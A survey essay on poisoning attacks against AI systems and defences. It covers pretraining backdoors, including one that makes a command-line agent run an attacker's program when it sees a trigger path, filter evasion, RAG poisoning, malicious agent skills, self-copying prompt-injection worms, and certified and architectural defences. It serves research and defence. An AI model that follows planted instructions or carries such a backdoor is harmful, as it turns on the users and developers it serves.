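Some website owners object to AI companies collecting their work, and a few of them deliberately serve bad text to crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines three tools for doing this. Nepenthes and Iocaine are tarpits, which lead a crawler through an endless maze of generated pages to waste its time. Poison Fountain supplies text and code with deliberate mistakes, which website owners can pass on to suspected crawlers. The researchers read 322 of its documents and found false facts, misused functions or broken logic in 68% of them. One sports report, for example, mentions a nonexistent team, the "Fort Worth Astros".

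Some of this material reaches training data. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three sites that ran such tools. Of these, 495 came from a Nepenthes maze and 14 from Poison Fountain. Zhang and colleagues also searched part of FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl, and found one page from the maze among more than 443 million documents. The tools' developers ran all three sites, so these figures don't show that ordinary website owners have had any effect.

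The researchers also ran samples through the filtering procedures of three text datasets. The table shows the share of documents that passed.

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes text, imitating web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine text | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

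Poison Fountain's text passed two of the filters more often than ordinary pages did, partly because most ordinary pages are not in English. DCLM's filter also rejected 99.8% of a sample of genuine technical documentation, so its low pass rate for Poison Fountain does not show that it detects falsehoods. On DCLM's quality score alone, 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text passed, compared with 11.2% of real English pages.

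Code filters did no better. The filtering procedure for StarCoder2, a model that writes code, accepted 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of real code. StarCoder2 is trained on code repositories rather than web pages, so the poisoned code would reach it only if somebody uploaded it to a repository.

Small changes in format can matter more than content. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the pages of another tarpit and found that 91.9% passed FineWeb's filters. Without the full stop at the end of each paragraph, only 16.4% passed. Deduplication is just as easy to avoid. It removed most of the pages from a tarpit that reused the same text under many addresses, but only 16 of the 525 pages captured from Poison Fountain and the Nepenthes maze, which generate fresh text.

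Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this material, so its effect is unknown. Random mistakes in training data usually do little harm to large models, so scattered errors about many subjects may matter less than a much smaller number of documents that all teach the same thing.

### What 250 documents can do

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many such documents it takes to create a backdoor. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, and was meant to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

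The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. An increase of 50 was enough to mean visibly damaged text, and the trigger caused an increase of more than 200. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it.

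Clean pretraining text does not necessarily dilute the poison, because a backdoor's trigger hardly ever appears in it. Backdoors can survive fine-tuning for the same reason. Larger models also learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

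The poisoned documents in this experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment in Graf and colleagues' study had perhaps 50, so it is unclear whether 250 surviving comments would be enough.

### A backdoor that runs commands

A poisoned agent that can use a computer could do far more damage than a model that produces gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned web text could make such an agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned the models into command-line agents, which carry out requests by typing commands. This later training used only clean data, in three steps: examples of good answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and practice on tasks that a computer can check.

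The trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name. Such a path could appear in an ordinary request from that company's staff, so the attacker would not have to plant anything on their computers. Hu and colleagues gave the agents 995 requests with such paths, 32 times each. The largest model issued the malicious command at least once for 92.7% of the requests, and in 50.9% of all tries. If every request had carried the same 50.9% risk, practically every request would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries. So the backdoor must be strong for some requests and weak or absent for others.

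Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning, because the poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

The 92.7% came from poisoned documents that stated the rule in plain prose, for instance as a note about a software change. Documents that showed an agent obeying the rule in a chat produced only 3.2%. A filter that looks for suspicious chat transcripts would therefore catch only the weaker attack.

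### Counting documents or percentages

The two experiments seem at first to disagree about how much poison an attacker needs. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, which is 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents. That is 2,000 times as many documents as Souly and colleagues used.

Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts on the largest model, with a rare string as the trigger. With 2,500 documents, or roughly 500,000 tokens, 1.4% of requests set off the backdoor at least once in 32 tries. At the full 0.1%, this rose to 20.0%. The small figures are unreliable, because only one model was trained at each level and a dose 20 times larger than the smallest gave 0.8%. Still, 500,000 tokens is close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, but produced only a very weak backdoor, probably because the task was harder. The backdoor had to produce an exact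 command even after further training, whereas Souly and colleagues tested for a crude effect straight after pretraining.

Hu and colleagues used the same amount of text for every size of model. Their results therefore cannot show whether an agent backdoor needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the data. For large models the difference is enormous:

| Tokens in the training data | Share taken up by 250 long documents | Tokens in a 0.1% share |
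|---|---|---|
| 12 billion (Souly and colleagues' smallest model) | 0.0035% | 12 million |
| 100 billion (Hu and colleagues) | 0.0004% | 100 million |
| 260 billion (Souly and colleagues' largest model) | 0.00016% | 260 million |
| 15 trillion (an illustrative large model) | 0.000003% | 15 billion |

Suppose the attacker posts comments of 50 tokens each, and about 4% of them survive. Placing 100 million tokens would take 50 million comments, a very large but possible spam campaign. Placing 15 billion would take more than 7 billion comments, which is hardly realistic. The estimated danger to the largest models therefore depends heavily on which rule holds, and nobody has tested this for agents.

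### What small models cannot show

The largest commercial models are much bigger than any in these experiments, and the results differ on how size changes the effect of poisoning. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the backdoor worked more often in larger models, on 13.1% of requests in the smallest and 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues trained models to prefer one company over its competitor, without a trigger. Before fine-tuning, the poison raised the rate at which models preferred that company by about 19 percentage points at every size. After fine-tuning on clean data, the effect was 7.4 points in a model with 65 million parameters and 2.6 points in one with 1.3 billion.

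Both results could be right. Later training includes many ordinary questions that may correct a general preference, but it rarely includes the exact situation that sets off a backdoor. This would suggest hidden triggers are the greater worry in large models, although the two studies also differ in their models, data and measurements.

Commercial developers also often use far more text for each parameter, add a middle stage with carefully chosen data, and spend much longer on the later training. Their filters are mostly private. Any of these practices could weaken a backdoor or leave it intact. Hu and colleagues also planted only a fixed command, so their results do not show whether poison could teach a coding agent to add a different security flaw to each program it writes.

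### Which defences an informed attacker can write around

Defences that judge only the text are weak against attackers, who can choose their wording. Quality filters accept fluent falsehoods, rewriting preserves them, and deduplication misses copies that are worded differently. Developers should still use these tools, because they remove a lot of low-quality text and some careless attacks. But attackers can test their text on the filters of open datasets before publishing it, and a filter would have to catch almost everything they publish to keep out a few hundred documents.

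Later training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Souly and colleagues saw one backdoor weaken slowly as they continued pretraining on clean text. But in Hu and colleagues' largest model, the share of requests that set off the backdoor was 92.0% after the first step of later training and 92.7% after the last. Checking the finished model has the same limits as those described for downloaded models.

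Limits on sources are more promising because an attacker can't get around them with better wording. A developer can remove comment sections before filtering, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and exclude sites known to run poisoning tools. It can also cap how much text it takes from each site. If the cap is ten documents, an attacker who wants to place 250 needs at least 25 sites. The attacker can buy more domains, so the cap has to be low enough to make the attack expensive, and sites with the same owner should count as one. These rules also remove useful text, and they may do the most harm in languages with few websites, where a small amount of poison makes up a larger share of the data.

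Developers should use both hashes and delayed snapshots, since each blocks a particular kind of attack. None of these measures can guarantee clean data, so developers should also restrict which commands an agent may run without approval. Some training methods come with a proof that a limited number of poisoned examples will not change a model's answer, but the proof is useful only if the developer can keep the number within that limit.

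## Training so that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change the result

Filters and limits on sources let some planted documents through, so a developer may want a training method whose result doesn't change when only a few get in. Statisticians have studied a simpler form of this problem for decades. For example, an attacker might replace the largest of the measurements 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 with values of a million each.

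| Values replaced | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One | 200,008 | 10 | 10 |
| Two | 400,005 | 333,340 | 10 |
| Three | 600,003 | 666,670 | 1,000,000 |

The median is the middle value. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest of the five values and averages the other three. A method's breakdown point is the share of the values an attacker must control to move the result as far as they like. With five values, it is one fifth for the mean, two fifths for the trimmed mean and three fifths for the median. In large samples, it approaches zero for the mean and one half for the median.

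The statistician Peter Huber gave the standard model of bad data in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964). Each value comes from the honest distribution *G* with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise from some arbitrary distribution *H*:

*F* = (1 − ε)*G* + ε*H*

In this model, chance decides which values are bad. An attacker who sees the honest values before choosing which ones to replace can do more harm. If, instead of the 11 and the 12, he replaces the 8 and the 9 with a million each, the median rises from 10 to 12. He still can't push it outside the range of the honest values.

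### One vote for each part of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into *k* parts, trains one model on each part, and returns the most common answer among the models.

A hash of each example decides which part it goes to, and the hash must depend only on that example. If the developer instead split the examples in order, a thousand to a part, inserting one example at the front would shift examples across every boundary and change every model. Training must also be deterministic, so that the same part always produces the same model.

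Suppose an attacker now inserts one example. It lands in one part. The other parts are exactly as they were, so their models cast the same votes as before. At worst, the affected model switches from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the leader has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the result therefore cannot change as long as the number of insertions is at most

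⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*)/2⌋

where *t* is 1 if a tie goes to the runner-up and 0 if it goes to the leader. With 1,000 models voting 620 to 300, the answer is certified against 159 insertions, or 160 if ties favour the leader. Deleting an example counts the same as inserting one. Editing an example counts as two changes, because the old version disappears from one part and the new version may land in another.

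The proof also shows that if the training data already contain up to 159 planted examples, models trained without them would have given the same answer. This covers backdoors too, provided the votes are counted on the actual input, including any trigger. A system could refuse to answer whenever the lead in votes is too small. The certificate shows only that the planted examples did not change the answer, which may still be wrong.

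Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
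| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

No certificate can exceed *k*/2, so using more models raises the maximum. But each model then learns from fewer examples, and on harder tasks the models agree less often. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 leaves each with about 200 images instead of 1,000, and the median certificate falls from 9 to 5. Accuracy is also much lower than that of an ordinary network trained on all the images, which gets more than 90% right.

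### Getting more from the same votes

Later methods calculate more precisely how much damage a poisoned example can do. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) describes a method that trains several models on each example. A poisoned example then reaches more models, but some of them already vote against the leading class, so it rarely does the greatest possible damage. This raised the share of certified test images by up to 3.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but required training many times more models.

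*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting between the top two answers. In the example above, the 80 models that voted for neither would now choose between them. If 60 prefer the leader, the second round ends 680 to 320, and the attacker needs at least 180 insertions to overturn it. The full certificate also has to rule out attacks on the first round. With 50 parts, and 32 models trained on each part to steady its vote, this method certified 47.6% of CIFAR-10 test images against 20 insertions, compared with 19.9% for Finite Aggregation with the same number of models.

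*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) makes another improvement by calculating how many changed labels each model can withstand, rather than assuming that one is enough to change its vote. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2. The standard certificate covers two changed labels. But if each vote takes at least 40 changed labels to change, an attacker must change three votes and so needs at least 120. On CIFAR-10, ten models trained on separate parts of the data and certified this way tolerated up to 26.5% more changed labels than 1,000 models with the standard count. The exact calculation applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks and to attackers who can alter only labels, so it does not cover someone who plants new web pages.

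Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that no defence can tolerate more than about *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*, where *n* is the smallest number of clean examples needed to learn the task. At that level, a random draw of *n* examples contains about one poisoned example on average. They prove the conjecture for several simplified tasks. If it holds generally, the way to stronger protection is to learn from fewer examples. They doubled the certified tolerance to poisoning on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB, with no loss of accuracy, by changing how they generated altered copies of the training images.

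### What it would take to stop 250 documents

Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant a backdoor in a language model. Certifying an answer against 250 inserted documents requires it to lead by 501 votes, or 500 if ties favour the leading answer. Even if the vote were unanimous, this would require at least 500 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the corpus. If 70% of the models voted for the leading answer and 20% for the runner-up, about 1,000 models would be needed, each trained on 0.1%.

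The largest model in that experiment had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. A 0.2% share is 520 million tokens, which at the same ratio is enough for a model with 26 million parameters. Training 500 such models would take about 1/500 as much computing as training the original, because the computing needed grows roughly with parameters times tokens. But a vote among them can't supply knowledge or skill that almost none of them has. Keeping each model at 13 billion parameters wouldn't solve this, because each would still have seen too little text. It would also mean running 500 large models to produce every word.

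Smaller experiments already show that using multiple networks slows classification. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) used 1.28 million images and made each network narrower as the number of networks grew. Training 16 of them took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for a single full-width network, but classifying the test images took six to eight times as long.

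A few large parts might still make an attack harder in practice. Suppose a developer splits the 260 billion tokens into five parts of 52 billion, which is within the range that Souly and colleagues tested. The certificate covers at most two poisoned documents. But in their experiments 100 documents were too few to corrupt a model and 250 were enough, so an attacker who has to corrupt three of the five models would need between 300 and 750. This is an estimate for one kind of backdoor, not a proof, and the developer has to train five models, each on only a fifth of the text.

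A developer could also hash the name of the website instead of the document. All pages from one site would then go to the same model, and the same proof would cover an attacker who controls a limited number of sites, however many pages each one has. This is more useful because a spammer can write a thousand pages more easily than he can acquire a thousand established sites. Hashing by site doesn't suit sites such as Wikipedia, where many people write and all the text would go to one model.

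### Certificates for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning needs much less data, so splitting the data is more realistic. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divided 50,000 examples of an AI agent calling tools into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small language model on each part. The ensemble of copies picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 training examples, or 0.5% of them, to make the agent issue a particular wrong call.

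They reach such high figures partly because they certify only that one specific harmful answer won't win, which is easier than guaranteeing that nothing will change. In the vote of 620 to 300, an attacker needs to switch about 160 votes to put the runner-up first, but about 310 to put an answer with no votes first. This narrower guarantee suits a payment agent, where a few outputs are dangerous and most changes of wording are harmless.

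A guarantee against any change is much weaker for long answers, because the models vote on each token and one changed token affects everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker also split a set of human preferences among 20 models. Developers use such data to teach a model which of two answers people like better. The standard vote certified, on average, about the first six tokens of an answer against one poisoned example, and less than one token against nine. The method is also slow when the models run one after another. On a single graphics processor, the 500 tool-calling models took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

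Voting can help even when more data is poisoned than the proof covers. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any of their certificates allow, voting cut the success rate of the most effective attack from 48.9% to 5.7%.

However, all of these models start from the same pretrained base, so a backdoor in the base, like those Hu and colleagues planted, could make every copy vote for the same wrong answer. A certificate for fine-tuning is therefore not enough without some other reason to trust the base model.

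Other recent defences come without a proof, and their results cover only the attacks that researchers tested. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuning models to follow instructions, the defender deliberately poisons 1% of the training data, which brought the success rate of the tested attacks close to zero. Smaller amounts did not reliably stop the stronger triggers. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) finds that further training on trusted data often helps, though not against every attack. These methods cost less than training 500 models, and a developer who can't afford a certificate may reasonably use them.

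### Training on updates from many parties

In federated learning, phones or hospitals each train a copy of a model on their own data and send a central server only the resulting change in the model's weights, called an update. The server usually averages the updates, so one participant can move the average anywhere by sending a huge update, just as a single false value moved the mean of five numbers.

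Researchers proposed replacing the average with more robust rules. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues introduced Krum in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), and Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed the median and the trimmed mean in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018).

| Rule | What the server does | Attackers allowed among 50 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Takes the middle value for each weight | 24 |
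| Trimmed mean | Drops the *b* highest and *b* lowest values for each weight, then averages the rest | *b*, which can be at most 24 |
| Krum | Assumes at most *f* attackers and picks the update closest to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours | 23, since *n* must exceed 2*f* + 2 |

These limits stop attackers from moving the result without bound, but *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers can do serious damage with small steps. Suppose 10 of the 50 participants are attackers. For a given weight, the 40 honest updates follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The attackers all send a value 0.25σ above the honest mean. About 16 honest values lie above that and 24 below, so the attackers' value is the median. The trimmed mean keeps it too, because it is far from the extremes.

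Krum does even worse. If a model has *d* weights that vary independently, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2*d*σ². The attackers all send the same update, which shifts each weight by only 0.25σ. Its squared distance is about 1.06*d*σ² from each honest update and zero from the other attackers' copies. The malicious update is therefore closer to the others than any honest one is, so Krum selects it.

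One such step does little harm, but the harm builds up because the attackers push the same way every round, while honest errors vary in direction and partly cancel. After 100 rounds, the random error in an average of 40 honest updates adds up to about 1.6σ, and the attackers' push to 25σ. In one of Baruch and colleagues' tests, corrupting 20% of the participants reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%.

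Karimireddy, He and Jaggi replied in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021) that the server must also use earlier rounds. Each participant sends a running average of its recent updates, and the server limits how far each average can move the result from the previous round's. If the running average gives the newest update a weight of one tenth, and honest errors are independent, the spread of the honest averages falls to about 23% of σ. The attackers have to stay within that narrower spread, so their push shrinks from 0.25σ to about 0.06σ. The guarantee still requires that attackers remain below a fixed minority and that honest participants have similar data. If one hospital treats mostly children, its honest updates may look like an attack, and the extra variation makes real attacks harder to detect.

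The limit on attackers also applies to each round separately. Suppose 20% of all devices are malicious and the server picks ten at random each round. The median can tolerate four attackers among ten. The chance of drawing five or more is 3.3% in a single round, but the chance of this happening at least once in 100 rounds is 96%. Picking more devices per round makes it much rarer.

The share of attackers to expect depends on who can join. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that many published attacks assume an unrealistic share of malicious devices, and that in services with very large numbers of real users, simple defences work well against attempts to ruin a model's accuracy. An attacker would have to take over a great many phones to reach 20% of such a service. Where anyone can register new participants for free, an attacker can create that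 share himself, so the operator has to verify identities before relying on any of these limits.

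## Letting a running system read shared documents and tools

Many assistants look things up before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program called a retriever searches the web or a company's files and passes the best matches to the model along with the user's question. An agent also reads a description of each tool it can use to decide when to use it. Anyone who can edit one of these texts can influence every system that reads it, starting with the next request and without any retraining.

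The model receives the user's request, the documents and the tool descriptions as one text, and it cannot reliably distinguish information from commands. A document can therefore mislead the model with a false statement or give it instructions that it may follow, which is called prompt injection.

### Five planted texts among millions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack that uses false statements. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds five short texts to the database that the retriever searches. The attacker cannot read the database or query the model.

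The retriever turns the question and every text into lists of numbers and selects the five texts whose numbers best match the question's. A planted text therefore has to match the question well enough to be selected and then lead the model to give the false answer. The researchers wrote a separate part of the text for each purpose. The table shows their results with the model PaLM 2 on 100 questions per database.

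| Database | Honest texts | Correct answers without the attack | Attacker's answer with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2.7 million | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5.2 million | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8.8 million | 83% | 91% |

Both parts contributed to the attack's success. On Natural Questions, the persuasive part alone succeeded 69% of the time. Texts that only repeated the question always reached the model but succeeded 3% of the time.

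The size of the database gave no protection, because the model received only five texts and nearly all of them were planted. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved texts include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. That is much harder to arrange on the open web, at least for questions that many good pages answer.

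*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a more realistic mixture, inserting one malicious passage into the top ten Google results for each question. In two small models, a planted falsehood succeeded on 37–38% of general questions and 76–80% of questions about recent news. An injected instruction succeeded on 66–97% of questions. The models probably resisted better on general questions because they could already answer more of them without the search results. A single malicious passage can therefore be enough, but the study placed it directly among the results and did not test how hard that would be for an attacker. Current models may also resist these attacks better.

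### Malicious add-ons for agents

Agents can also download skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a particular kind of task. The agent OpenClaw became very popular in the first half of 2026, and its users share skills through a public registry called ClawHub. A skill is more dangerous than an ordinary web page because the agent is supposed to follow its instructions.

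The security firm Koi began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), the firm found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February a second team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their download counts. Their malware stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to language models. To publish a skill, they needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. The waiting period did little to stop them, since attackers can open accounts in advance.

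Later scans found lower rates. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills among the 66,157 on ClawHub in April, and *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 among about 150,000 in seven registries. The studies used different detectors, so the lower rates don't prove that the problem shrank. The counts are also minimums, because people reviewed only the skills that a program had flagged. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) observed attackers republishing the same skill under new names and accounts, which further complicates the counting.

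Registries that scan their skills still miss many malicious ones. Of the 400 that *MalSkills* confirmed, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that claim to run security checks. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 ClawHub skills and found that they disagreed on 38%.

Most of these attacks deliver ordinary malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills, and 607 of them told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. The precautions for software packages therefore also apply here, above all running the agent where it cannot reach passwords or keys. A few skills attacked the agent itself, including two that rewrote the agent's description of its own identity and goals. A malware scanner may miss such a skill because the harmful part is plain English.

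ClawHub removed most of what researchers found. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 skills were still identifiable in the registry. Removal stops new downloads, but an agent that has already installed a skill may keep its copy.

### Instructions that copy themselves

An agent that both reads and writes messages can pass an attack on. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) summarises two early demonstrations. Morris II used text that made an AI application repeat it in its own output, where the next application would read it. Prompt Infection spread instructions directly between models that worked together.

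*AgentWorm* (2026) adds persistence by getting its instructions into a settings file that the agent loads at the start of every session. The infected agent then passes them on through channels such as shared chats. Language models tend to paraphrase what they copy, which can stop the instructions from working, so *AgentWorm* had to include a check on the wording.

Researchers built these worms themselves, so the experiments show that copying is possible but not how far a worm would spread among real users. That depends on how many agents each infected agent reaches and how often they follow the worm's instructions. If an infected agent reaches ten others and each follows the instructions 20% of the time, it infects two on average, and the worm spreads. If better training or filtering reduces the rate to 5%, it infects 0.5 on average, and the worm dies out. A defence that lets through one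 attack in 20 can therefore stop an epidemic, though it would be poor protection against someone who can keep trying on one victim. The calculation assumes that the attacker does not improve the text in response.

The kind of persistence described in *AgentWorm* requires the agent to have write access to its startup file. Operators can make that file read-only and require a person to approve any change, which prevents this persistence whatever the malicious text says.

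### The dispute over propaganda sites

The best-known claim of a large attack through web pages concerns Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The AI Incident Database cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and few people visit them. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, concluded that the articles were really aimed at AI models. People now call this tactic LLM grooming.

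NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the Russia-linked Pravda network had spread. In March 2025 it reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers, according to The Decoder. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in chatbot answers, Wikipedia references and the notes that X users attach to posts.

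Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, repeating each one four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited the network. Only four answers used one of its sites to support a false claim.

The kind of question made a large difference:

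| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers that cited the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Questions from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure details found only in the network's stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The overall rate would have been zero with only the first kind of question and 12.5% with only the third. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search turns up whatever exists. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for choosing obscure questions that would get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had warned readers about the claim.

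The choice of questions can't explain the whole gap, because even NewsGuard's questions led to few citations in the second study. Alyukov and colleagues tested fewer chatbots than NewsGuard did. They also ran their test on a single day, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its results, so the companies might already have corrected some answers. In a small retest that November, the Australian university UTS (2025) found that ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested, but this too came after the publicity.

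The two explanations are also compatible. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), NewsGuard believed the network was targeting the pages chatbots retrieve. Such an attack would work best on subjects nobody else covers, which is the pattern Alyukov and colleagues found. Their results are good evidence against the idea that propaganda has broadly changed chatbots' answers, but weak evidence against a deliberate attack on search results. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that somebody may create a data void on purpose. Neither study measured how often ordinary users ask such questions, so neither percentage describes the risk to the public.

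### Letting each document vote

A defender can limit the influence of a bad document without recognising it. Xiang and colleagues' system, RobustRAG, has the model answer the question separately from each document and then combines the answers. A corrupted document can ruin the answer drawn from it but cannot make the model ignore the other documents, because the model never reads them together.

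Suppose an assistant retrieves ten documents to find the year a bridge opened, and two of them are corrupted. Of the eight honest documents, five give 1932, two give 1931 and one doesn't mention the date. The attacker does best by adding his two votes to 1931, but 1932 still wins by five votes to four. If only four honest documents gave 1932, he could force a tie. The correct answer always wins when its lead among the honest documents is larger than the number of corrupted ones.

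Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so RobustRAG counts keywords. It keeps those that appear in enough of the separate answers, then asks the model to write a final answer from them without seeing the documents. In the standard setting for short answers, a keyword must appear in two answers out of ten. This excludes a word that comes from only one corrupted document, but not a word that two corrupted documents share. A defender who expects two corrupted documents must raise the threshold to three, which also removes more correct words.

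With one corrupted passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct short answer to 26–38% of questions, depending on the model, dataset and method. Against the attacks they tested, the system answered 51–72% of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to at most 15%. When there was no attack, accuracy on short questions fell by at most seven percentage points, and answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. Quality fell more for longer texts. In one model, keyword counting reduced the quality score for short biographies from 78 to 65 out of 100.

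The guarantee fails when half of the documents are corrupted. It also assumes that each document is a separate source. On a subject that hardly anyone else covers, a network of 150 sites could supply all ten results and decide the vote. A search service can reduce this risk by counting sites with the same owner or the same text as one source, and by declining to answer when too few independent sources remain. Voting also works poorly when an answer must combine facts from several documents.

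### Separating reading from acting

Voting protects an answer, but an agent also acts, so it needs protection against instructions in the text it reads. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. An ordinary agent reads the emails before it decides on its next step, so an instruction in one of them could make it forward the whole mailbox to a stranger.

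CaMeL, a design from 2025, divides the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a complete plan as a short program, such as fetching the emails, having them summarised and sending the result to a colleague. The second model reads the emails and writes the summary, but it cannot use any tools. A malicious email can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step to the plan or change the recipient. CaMeL also labels each piece of data with its origin, and ordinary software checks these labels before a sensitive action. A rule might forbid payments to an account number that came from an untrusted document.

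Some tasks can't be planned completely in advance, such as adding a meeting to the calendar only if an email asks for one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a related design that handles them. Its planner works step by step but normally sees only the names of untrusted texts, not their contents. When the planner needs to know whether an email requests a meeting, the second model can answer only yes or no. An attacker may be able to change that answer but can't use it to give the planner a new command.

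FIDES's designers tested it on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks and attacks. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded against FIDES with its rules switched on. The table shows how many tasks each completed when there was no attack.

| Kind of task | Ordinary agent | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 59.0% |
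| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 47.6% |

Much of the loss came from the model's difficulty in working with hidden text, and a more capable model reduced this loss. With OpenAI's o1 and the rules switched off, FIDES did only about 6% worse than an ordinary agent. The rest of the loss came from tasks that the rules forbid, such as following the instructions in a file.

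*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) repeated the comparison for CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Switching on CaMeL's rules stopped every attack but roughly halved the share of tasks completed, to 37.5%. The plan alone should stop most attacks, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, a normal plan has no step that the attacker could exploit. The rules are needed for the other 47. They also caught a mistake by the planner. When a user asked CaMeL to follow a file's instructions exactly, the planner wrote a program that would carry out whatever the file said, which undid the separation.

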